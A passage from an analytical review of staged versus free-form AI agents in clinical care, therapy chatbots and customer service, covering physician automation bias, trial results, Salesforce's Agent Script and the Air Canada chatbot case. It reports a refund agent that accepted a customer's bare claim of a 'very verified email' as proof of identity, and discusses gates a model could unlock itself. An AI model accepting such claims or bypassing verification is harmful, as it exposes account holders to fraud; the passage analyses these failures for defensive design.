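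The safety result comes from a selected group of patients. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Nobody in the study needed AMIE to send them to an emergency department, the task at the centre of the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, so they may have been more cooperative than they would be at home.

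Live supervision took up a physician's time for each chat, on top of the appointment. The clinic's ordinary review was less dependable. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), treating clinicians reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary. The appointments went ahead anyway because they didn't require that review. If the review had been a gate, those patients would have had to wait. Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

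### Reviewers who defer to the draft

An approval gate protects patients only if the reviewer notices bad drafts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, makes reviewers less likely to notice them.

The most relevant experiment concerns physicians' review of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which is much like approving g-AMIE's message. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Biro and colleagues (2025) found that primary care physicians sent 35–45% of the drafts containing errors unedited, although 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At that rate, if one draft in ten were faulty, physicians would still approve about seven faulty messages for every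 hundred drafts.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The test was harsh because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

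There is less evidence on the effects of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI advice and changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of them, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make those errors larger. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the experts.

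Clinicians can improve a draft's wording and still miss its errors, so reports of frequent editing in clinics don't necessarily contradict these experiments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) covers an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. g-AMIE's overseers also edited often, mostly to shorten the text or add a precaution, and the raters still found fault with 43.3% of the messages.

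### Designing the approval step

Some obvious remedies have disappointing results, including training the reviewers and having the AI explain itself. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

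Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the perceived support may not have caused the change, since an especially plausible error might both seem well supported and change the physician's mind. A reviewer who sees a citation still has to check whether it supports the conclusion.

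Asking reviewers for their own view first is more promising. Chanda and colleagues did this, and their physicians resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases overall. That is better than the mammography results, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Vedadi and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a recommendation and can reduce over-reliance. The cockpit could show the transcript first and ask the reviewer for a likely diagnosis before revealing g-AMIE's, but this would take up some of the time the system is supposed to save. The order may not matter much, however. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

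Overseers in the g-AMIE interviews suggested changes that would be easier to make. They wanted the patient's history in bullet points instead of a long paragraph, and they wanted to know whether they were reviewing for an emergency department or a family practice. The effect of these changes on errors has not been measured, but both would leave the reviewer more time for the medical content.

Whatever the design, a clinic needs to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Approval logs and edit counts don't show whether reviewers would have stopped a dangerous draft. The clinic could use the same method as the experiments, adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the physicians catch on a busy afternoon. It would have to block those drafts from reaching patients.

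## How users and nurses judge staged conversations

A staged system can follow its procedure perfectly and still fail if people find it tiresome and stop using it. Two 2026 studies asked people to judge staged conversations. Users rated a therapy chatbot after eight days in one study, and specialist nurses compared answers for cancer patients with a catheter in the other.

### A therapy chatbot with 12 stages

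*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared three Farsi-language chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. Two taught the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-administered therapy in which people imagine a caring bond between their adult self and their childhood self.

In the staged version, a program takes the user through 12 stages. After a greeting, the chatbot asks how the user feels and stays in that stage for at least two user messages, even if the first is clear. One model call then checks whether the answers are enough to move on, and another classifies the mood as positive or negative. Users in a good mood go straight to the offer of an exercise, while those in a bad mood first discuss the cause, again for at least two messages, and can switch to an open conversation of at least four. If the user accepts an exercise, the chatbot explains it, asks how it went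 and offers another. If the user declines, the chatbot closes the session.

The two-message minimum is a simple way to prevent the model from ending a stage after a single reply, though the model can still misjudge whether it has enough information. A common complaint about CLARITY, the medical routing system described earlier, was that it asked too few questions.

The second version used the same instructions and therapy knowledge in a prompt that covered the whole procedure. The third was an unguided model with a short prompt and no knowledge of the therapy.

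### More natural, but not clearly better

The researchers randomly assigned 66 volunteers to the three versions without telling them which one they had. After eight days, the volunteers rated their chatbot from 1 to 5. Lower scores are better for off-topic replies.

| Measure | Stages (22 people) | Whole-procedure prompt (23) | Unguided model (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
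| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Ease of use | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.79 |

The staged version scored higher for naturalness than the whole-procedure prompt, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The difference is large, about one standard deviation, and its p-value of 0.0018 would remain significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. This contradicts the fear that stages make a chatbot sound mechanical, but the model judges that scored Dennis and colleagues' conversations did not rate the orchestrated ones as more natural.

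The staged version also had the best average on every other measure except empathy, where the unguided model scored highest. These differences may be due to chance. With about 22 people per group, a trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so this trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust or empathy.

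The ratings are also based on little use. The staged chatbot sent each person an average of 21 messages over the eight days, compared with 15 for the whole-procedure prompt and 10 for the unguided model. A user in a bad mood needs about nine messages to get through all the stages, so 21 replies are enough for little more than two complete sessions. The staged chatbot's higher count may not reflect greater interest, because its minimums force users to send more messages before they reach an exercise.

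### What else differed between the versions

Unlike the others, the staged chatbot summarised the conversation every three messages, kept the summaries for later sessions, and chose exercises to suit the user. A program narrowed the 27 exercises to those appropriate for the user's day and level, and a model picked one for the user's current mood and adapted it. The whole-procedure prompt followed a fixed schedule.

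Elahimanesh and colleagues explain that the staged version needed a shared memory because it uses several agents working together. But they could have given the single agent the same memory. Their conclusion that they "isolated structural effects" is too strong, and they concede in their list of limitations that the trial can't attribute the result to any one component.

The staged version's messages were also much shorter, averaging 230 characters, compared with 409 for the whole-procedure prompt and 635 for the unguided model. The researchers suggest that short exchanges feel more like talking to a therapist. If so, telling the model to write briefly might achieve much of the effect without stages. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the whole-procedure prompt produced shorter messages than the unguided model and scored no better for naturalness.

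The volunteers were mostly young, and 94% had a university degree. They did not need to have a mental health condition to take part, and the trial did not measure whether anyone felt less depressed or anxious afterwards.

### Nurses compare answers about catheter care

Many people having chemotherapy live at home with a catheter in a vein of the arm. They have to keep it clean, flush it and recognise the signs of infection. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability*, built a chatbot for these patients at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul and tested it in three versions, each of which added one layer to the last:

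- GPT-4o-mini with extra training on 50 example consultations
- the same model with a search of the hospital's patient leaflets
- the same model and search with 30 small state machines, each for one problem or question

A model call matches the patient's question to a state machine. If a patient reports a fever, for example, the state machine asks for the temperature and sends anyone above 38°C for immediate medical care. The state machine starts only if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.8. Otherwise the chatbot answers from the leaflets. The chatbot also leaves the state machine if it can't interpret a reply as yes or no.

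Three nurses, each with at least ten years of experience with these catheters, read the three versions' answers to 43 questions based on real patients' enquiries. At least two nurses preferred the staged version on 34 questions (79%). They gave it its highest scores, 4.67 out of 5, for practical instructions and for adapting to the patient's circumstances.

The model with leaflet search did surprisingly badly, scoring 1.67 for accuracy and rating below the model without it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the search often added irrelevant text, because it always retrieved three passages and the leaflets are brief.

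The state machines added expert advice on each problem as well as control over the conversation, because two oncology nurses had written the decision trees behind them. The panel may have preferred the staged version more for that advice than for its stages. A fairer test would put the same decision trees into the prompt of a version without stages. The nurses on the panel were not supposed to know which version had written each answer, but they could probably recognize the staged version by its long exchanges.

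### When extra turns help and when they annoy

The three nurses rated the staged version lower for efficiency than the model with extra training alone, at 3.33 against 4.00, a difference of two points in total. Their comments explain the lower rating. One complained of many exchanges that led only to a telephone number. Another said that when a patient answered "no" to a question about a symptom, the chatbot said it could not advise in detail and told the patient to call the hospital. This nurse thought patients would wonder why they had not called in the first place.

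The first complaint concerns the design, because each state machine asks for one fact at a time. Lee and colleagues propose letting the model pick out several facts from one message and skip the questions those facts answer, as Sword Health's triage system already does. The second complaint concerns a branch that lacks useful advice, which the hospital could add.

Extra turns seem to have suited the therapy chatbot better. Talking about a feeling is part of the therapy, so a rule that keeps the user on the subject can help, whereas a patient whose catheter is bleeding wants to know what to do. The therapy users also judged conversations they had taken part in, while the nurses only read finished ones. Patients might tolerate extra turns more or less than the nurses expect.

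*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) reports that users of a chatbot that helps employees reinterpret stressful events liked the clarity of a guided session, but the guidance was in tension with natural conversation.

### Trials that measured symptoms

Woebot, an app its maker has since withdrawn, delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through scripted conversations. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested it on college students for two weeks against a control group that received only information. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, by about 0.44 standard deviations according to a later review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

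The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot in all three groups. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, but this before-and-after figure includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

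The trial tested Therabot with staff supervising it. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice.

### Why comparing these trials says little about stages

Comparing Woebot's result with Therabot's doesn't show that free conversation works better than a script, because the trials also differ in the participants' condition, the length of treatment, the control group and the amount of supervision, any of which could change the result. The main figures aren't directly comparable either, since Woebot's 0.44 is a difference between groups and Therabot's 51% is a change within one group.

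Pooling many trials doesn't solve the problem. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies. The figures below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean greater improvement than in the control group.

| Symptom | Rule-based chatbots (95% interval) | Language-model chatbots (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
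| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The language-model chatbots have higher averages, but their intervals are so wide that they could be far better than the rule-based ones or harmful. Their depression figure comes from only three studies. The control groups also differed, with three of the five language-model studies of anxiety comparing the chatbot with human care, while most of the rule-based studies used no treatment or a self-help book.

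Du and colleagues classify a chatbot by whether a language model interprets and writes the text, so their categories are also unsuitable for judging stages. All three Farsi chatbots count as language-model chatbots, including the one with 12 stages. Comparing scripted chatbots with language-model chatbots therefore tests the effect of what produces the text, but not of what controls the order of the conversation.

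*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Woebot's maker gave 160 adults either the rule-based app or a version in which a language model interpreted messages and wrote replies within the same program. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one. After two weeks, though, both groups reported about the same satisfaction and sense of a bond with the chatbot. The trial did not measure symptoms.

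### A structured chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test with symptom outcomes in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to one of three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that first asks about the user's problem and expectations and then guides them towards a small step. Another had nine unstructured conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third received nothing.

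The table gives the differences in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean a larger fall in symptoms, while for well-being a positive number is better.

| Outcome | ChatMind vs nothing | ChatGPT vs nothing | ChatMind vs ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.03 |
| Severity and effect of depression on daily life | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
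| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

Both chatbots significantly reduced depression symptoms compared with no treatment, and neither was significantly better than the other on any measure. The reductions were 2.7 and 2.5 points on a 27-point questionnaire, below the 3.3 points that clinicians commonly consider a meaningful change.

Structure may still make a difference. The 95% interval for the gap between the chatbots in depression symptoms runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so either could have an advantage nearly as large as the whole benefit of using a chatbot. Over a third of the participants did not complete the final survey. It is also unclear whether ChatMind is a stage-gated workflow, because Kuta and colleagues describe structured prompts and a "specialized architecture" but do not say that a program controls the steps.

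More people completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). The researchers suggest that ChatMind's fixed format may have put people off, but its users also had to obtain a promotional code. The figures also come from different sources, since the ChatMind app tracked its sessions while ChatGPT users confirmed their own each week.

### Liking a chatbot and getting better

A chatbot can get better in ways that users notice without improving their health. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The chatbots engaged users more and showed more empathy than rule-based systems, but depression fell by only 0.21 standard deviations more than in the control groups, and a stricter calculation could not rule out the possibility of no effect. Fourteen of the 20 trials had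 a high risk of bias.

Smooth conversation can also hide missing parts of a therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a comparison of real and synthetic dialogues for prolonged exposure, a treatment in which patients confront traumatic memories. The two sets were almost equally readable, at 89.2 and 88.1 on a standard scale, but they differed significantly in how they monitored the patient's distress and structured the session. People rating naturalness could easily miss these differences, even though a stage could require both tasks.

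Users' opinions may still matter to the outcome. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a 12-week trial in which university students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more, and this was indirectly linked to improvement. But students may also have felt more warmly towards the chatbot because they were already getting better. Naturalness is therefore worth measuring, but measuring it can't replace measuring symptoms.

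### A trial that would isolate the stages

With a few changes, the Farsi trial could measure the effects of stages and long-term memory separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to four versions: one with both stages and memory, one with only stages, one with only memory, and one with neither. All four should use the same model, therapy content, exercise selection and limit on message length. Comparing the two staged versions with the two unstaged ones would show the effect of stages, and regrouping the same participants by memory would show the effect of memory.

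The participants should have symptoms at the start, and the main outcome should be their score on a standard depression or anxiety questionnaire. A follow-up at three months is important because *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a review that found no substantial effects by then. Researchers should also log which exercises people complete so that, if the stages don't help, they can tell whether people skipped the exercises or did them without benefit.

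Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people on each side of the comparison is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

For d = 0.2, this gives 392 people using a chatbot with stages and 392 using one without. If as many dropped out as in the ChatMind trial, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,250 in total. Even that may be too few, because 0.2 is roughly the entire effect of generative chatbots on depression in the 20-trial analysis. If stages add half as much, the trial would need four times as many people.

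## How agent frameworks and customer-service companies divide control

Companies have deployed customer-service agents without waiting for trials of that size. Their engineers have had to decide which parts of a conversation to control with code and which to leave to the model.

Anthropic's December 2024 post *Building effective agents* supplied terms for that decision. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. This is close to the distinction between stage-gated workflows and free-form agents, but Anthropic's workflows also include designs without stages, such as running one prompt several times and taking a vote.

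Anthropic also uses the word "orchestrator" differently. In its "orchestrator-workers" pattern, the orchestrator is a model that splits a task into subtasks nobody planned in advance and assigns them to other model calls. Anthropic lists this pattern as a workflow, although a model chooses the steps.

The post advises developers to start with the simplest design, often a single model call, and to add steps only if they measurably improve the result. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so developers should test them in a closed environment and cap the number of rounds. Anthropic is also wary of frameworks, because their extra layers can hide the prompts and replies developers need to see when something breaks. A later guide, Anthropic's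 *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the distinction between workflows and agents, and describes agents as recovering from errors and persisting towards a goal.

Anthropic uses customer service as an example of both workflows and agents. For a workflow, it suggests sorting general questions, refund requests and technical problems into separate processes with their own prompts and tools. In an appendix, it calls customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents, because support conversations need both information and actions, ordinary software can carry out refunds, and a company can measure success by whether the customer's problem is resolved. Anthropic adds that several companies charge only for successful resolutions, which it takes as a sign that they are confident in their agents.

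That pricing does suggest that the agents close a lot of cases, but it is little evidence of whether they followed a procedure. The argument for looser agents is therefore stronger for a missing parcel, where the customer and the shop want the same thing, than for an identity check, which may protect someone who isn't in the conversation.

### Salesforce moves from prompts to scripts

Salesforce has used both approaches in Agentforce, its product for building agents. Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes the original engine as a *ReAct*-style loop. A model picked the topic that best matched the customer's request, then chose actions from that topic's list until it could answer. Each topic was a kind of stage, with its own instructions and tools, but the model decided the order of actions within it. Developers could filter the lists, but they couldn't make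 one action always follow another.

Salesforce's guide for software architects adds that this engine kept no lasting record of completed steps, so an agent could send a customer back to a step they had already finished.

In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a refund agent that Salesforce was testing in early 2025. When an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", the agent, which ran on a leading model, accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. The engineer had used no special technique to break the model's safeguards. In the new design, the program moves on to the refund only after a verification function returns success, so the customer's wording has no influence on that decision.

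Agents can also lose track of a task when the user digresses. In *Agentforce’s Agent Graph*, Mui describes a house builder's agent that helps visitors fill in an inquiry form. If a visitor asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may answer and then fail to return to the form. A program that stores the current position in the form can still identify which part comes next.

Salesforce addresses both problems with Agent Script, a language in which developers write fixed logic and prompts in the same file. Agent Script was still in a pilot in October 2025 (Winkelmeyer, 2025), and Salesforce made the new Agentforce generally available in February 2026.

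Some of the press took the change as a retreat. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* relayed a report by The Information that Salesforce's confidence in the models had slipped over the past year. One executive blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore specific instructions. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan interviewed Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, who rejected that reading. Thattai called the models remarkable and essential for conversation, but said that they can reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. The two executives disagree more about tone than about engineering, since both say that models can fail to follow instructions consistently.

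Salesforce has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells the proposed fix, and it has published little evidence of how well that fix works. *Doomprompting* states that agents follow carefully tuned instructions 95% of the time but gives no data. In October 2025, Mui reported better case resolution and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's own help site, but gave no figures. Those gains also seem to come from the older engine, because the scripted one was not yet on general release. Salesforce's accounts are therefore useful for learning how agents fail and what its engineers changed, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how many failures a script prevents.

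### Where a rule takes effect

A compiler turns the script into a graph, and a state machine runs the graph. The graph's main units are topics, now called subagents. The engine goes through a subagent's instructions when the conversation enters that subagent, after every tool result, and after every new customer message. On each pass, a rule can take effect in four places.

| Where the developer puts the rule | What it does | Can the model ignore it? | What can go wrong |
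|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Asks the model to do something | Yes | A customer can talk the model out of it |
| In a block that runs before the model | Runs code, such as an identity check | No | The code runs again after every tool call |
| In a condition on a tool | Hides the tool until a variable is true | No | The tool stays available if nothing resets the variable |
| In a block that runs after the model | Checks results and chooses the next subagent | No | Some actions make the engine skip the block |

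The traps in the last column could easily lead a developer to believe that a gate exists where it doesn't. If a developer has marked an action's output as displayable and the model selects it for display, the engine leaves the loop without running the final block. Salesforce advises moving any essential logic to the start of the next subagent. That protects the next step, but the customer has already seen the output, so the check can't stop a wrong message.

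One customer message can also trigger several passes, so a payment placed in the first block could go through more than once. A counter in the same block counts passes rather than customer messages.

A model may also call a hidden tool again on every pass, much as models repeated finished steps in the purchasing tests. This can happen if the condition that makes the tool available is still true after the tool has run and the prompt doesn't tell the model to stop. Salesforce recommends using a separate variable to record that the action has run and make the tool unavailable.

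It also warns developers never to let the model set the variable that opens a gate. Otherwise the refund agent could have read the "very verified email", set the identity status to verified, and unlocked the refund by itself.

Models still have plenty of influence in this design. Salesforce says that movement through the graph never involves a language model, but a model usually decides which subagent handles a request, and then chooses among the actions available within that subagent. Mui reports that Salesforce uses small models, of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, for routing and that many of these decisions take about 50 milliseconds. He describes their accuracy as strong but gives no figure. A figure would be useful because choosing the right chart was the weakest step in the medical flowchart system of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

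Mui explains that the stored position also lets a workflow pause, resume or recover after a failure. An approval gate depends on this, because a loan officer or physician may not respond until hours after the customer has left.

Mui names OpenAI's AgentKit, ElevenLabs' Workflow, and the tools Flowise and n8n as products moving in the same direction, in support of Salesforce's own strategy. But developers can draw a graph without putting code in charge of every transition. Dennis et al. and the Sword Health team, for example, both used LangGraph to build systems in which a model chose the route.

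### A bank transfer in Agent Script

Salesforce's guide uses the example of a transfer between two accounts. The agent first collects the source account, the destination account and the amount. Code checks that all three are present and that the amount is above zero. It then compares the amount with a limit, fetches the balance, and confirms that the balance covers the transfer. The transfer tool stays hidden until these checks change the variable `validation_passed` from false to true.

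When the tool runs, it takes both account numbers and the amount from stored variables, so the model doesn't have to copy them out of the conversation. This reduces the risk of errors like the mistaken credit score in JourneyBench but doesn't remove it. The system still has to turn the customer's words into an account number at the start, and a check that the field is filled can't detect a wrong account.

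If the balance is too low, the script calculates the shortfall and offers to transfer the available amount. The model only delivers the message. If the amount is over the limit, the agent offers three choices: transfer the maximum, split the sum into several transfers, or contact support. Offering to split the sum is strange in a guide about control, because if the bank set the limit to contain fraud, a thief who has got into the account can follow the agent's advice to get around it and still pass every check.

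As a rule of thumb, Mui asks how much "subjectiveness" each step of such a procedure can tolerate. Deciding whether a customer has proved their identity should involve no judgement, while the model can have almost complete freedom in wording a friendly request for an order number. The guide applies the same idea at every node, where anything a developer can express as code should be code. Kharrat, a product director for Agentforce, instead describes six levels of control for an agent, from subagents without instructions, through written instructions, grounding, variables and deterministic actions, to full control with Agent Script.

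Setting the level of control at each node fits the experimental evidence better than setting one level for the whole agent, since stages helped most when the next step depended on a recorded fact. A single level would apply equally to an identity check and a greeting.

### A ban that made an agent useless

Salesforce also describes a case in which it loosened control. According to its *The “Intern” in the Machine* (February 2026), the company first gave its own service agent a broad instruction to be helpful, and the agent recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. The team then banned any mention of other companies' products, but this prevented the agent from helping customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while keeping the identity of a Salesforce employee.

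The ban also stopped harmless answers, so in Ligatti and colleagues' terms it was at best sound but not transparent. A list of forbidden names can't distinguish a sentence that recommends a competitor from one that explains an integration, because the difference depends on meaning. Salesforce says the new instruction worked but doesn't report how often the agent still recommends a rival. An occasional lapse would cost it a sale, a much smaller loss than a refund to an impostor.

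The same article compares today's agents to interns who start with a script and earn more freedom as they prove reliable. That seems reasonable for the competitor rule but less convincing for identity checks, because banks don't let experienced staff skip those either. More experience with an agent might justify removing a script meant to keep it on course, but a lender with a legal duty to assess risk will still need evidence that the assessment took place.

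### Klarna changes its staffing

Klarna, a payments company, launched its AI assistant in early 2024. According to company figures reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents, which comes to about 3,300 chats per person, or roughly 150 per working day. Even if staff could handle several chats at once, many of these conversations must have been short.

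LangChain's *How Klarna's AI assistant redefined customer support at scale* (2025) partly describes the assistant's design. LangChain makes LangGraph, the framework the assistant uses, and presents Klarna as a satisfied customer. The assistant uses LangGraph to route requests to different tasks, including payments and refunds, and adapts its prompt to the situation. LangChain doesn't explain whether code or a model chooses the route, or what conditions a refund must meet. It also reports what share of "repetitive support tasks" the assistant has automated, but doesn't define those tasks. Its total of 2.5 million conversations "to date", in February 2025, is hard to reconcile with 2.3 million in one month a year earlier.

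In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began a pilot that brought in students, professionals and entrepreneurs as human agents, but its chatbot still handled two thirds of all inquiries at the time, CX Dive reported. On Klarna's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive.

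Klarna reversed a staffing policy. Siemiatkowski didn't blame the quality problem on skipped steps or a missing gate, and the assistant was already running on LangGraph when he made the remark. A customer who reaches a chatbot but wants a person may be unhappy with either architecture. The reversal is therefore evidence about how much service to automate and has no clear bearing on whether stages work.

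### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-documented failure of a customer-service chatbot is the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The failure did not involve any action by the chatbot.

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which excluded requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto for the next day and later a flight home, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed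 to the link.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

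The Air Canada case can't be counted as a failure of free-form agents, because it isn't known whether a language model invented the policy. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. A fixed script with outdated text could have produced the same sentence, and would then have given it to every customer who asked.

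The Air Canada case is still a good test for gates because most of those described so far would have missed the chatbot's error. The chatbot called no tools and skipped no steps, so neither limits on its tools nor a check on the order of its actions would have caught the mistake. Air Canada even had an effective gate on the refund itself, since its staff followed the airline's policy and refused to pay it, but that refusal led directly to the claim.

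A state machine might have helped if it had included a check for whether the customer had already travelled. Moffatt hadn't, so the correct branch would have given instructions for getting the reduced fare before the flight. But an author who believed in the 90-day rule would have written that error into the branch.

A gate suited to this case would check the reply before the customer sees it. A second model could compare the reply with the bereavement page and flag that the reply allows applications after travel while the page does not. g-AMIE uses a similar check to remove medical advice from its messages. Agentforce tests whether a reply agrees with the data the agent has retrieved, although this too is a model's judgement and can be wrong. The check also depends on the right reference text. If the chatbot had drawn on an old document that contained the 90-day rule, its reply would have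 passed a comparison with that document.

A simpler design would take the judgement away from the model. When a customer asks about a rule that affects what they pay, the program could insert the current text from the policy page and let the model write only the sentences around it. Because the page and the chatbot would share one copy of the rule, the chatbot could contradict the page only in the sentences the model wrote, so those would still be worth checking. The developer also has to recognise which questions need this treatment. Salesforce's guide recommends free reasoning for "low-stakes informational queries", and a question about bereavement fares could easily be mistaken for one.

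## What stages cost, and whether better models still need them

Suppose a loan applicant at the risk assessment stage asks to borrow $15,000 instead of $10,000 and says in the same message that they have lost their bank card. A free-form agent can block the card, redo the income check for the larger sum and carry on. A stage-gated workflow can do the same only if its designer planned for it.

### Writing and maintaining the procedure

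Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built fixed workflows for 19 benchmark tasks in about six weeks, with each author taking one to three tasks. They were also reading the literature and improving their software, so the workflows alone took less effort than six weeks suggests. But benchmark tasks come with known answers, while a lender's procedure also needs agreement from its lawyers and credit staff.

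In *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia consider hand-designed workflows a poor choice for a demonstration but a good one for work that a company repeats at scale. Their example is a fixed workflow that turns process diagrams into working agents. It cut the token cost of generating an agent by over 95% compared with two general coding assistants, and its agents matched the expected tool use 9 to 20 percentage points more often. The team drew all ten diagrams in the comparison, and each had exactly one correct path for any set of inputs, which favours a fixed method.

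However, each agent this workflow produces is a *ReAct* loop with the procedure in its prompt, rather than a series of stages. The team chose this design partly because customers correct themselves and change earlier decisions, and partly because staff who don't program can edit a prompt. It used fixed steps only for the engineering work, which is predictable.

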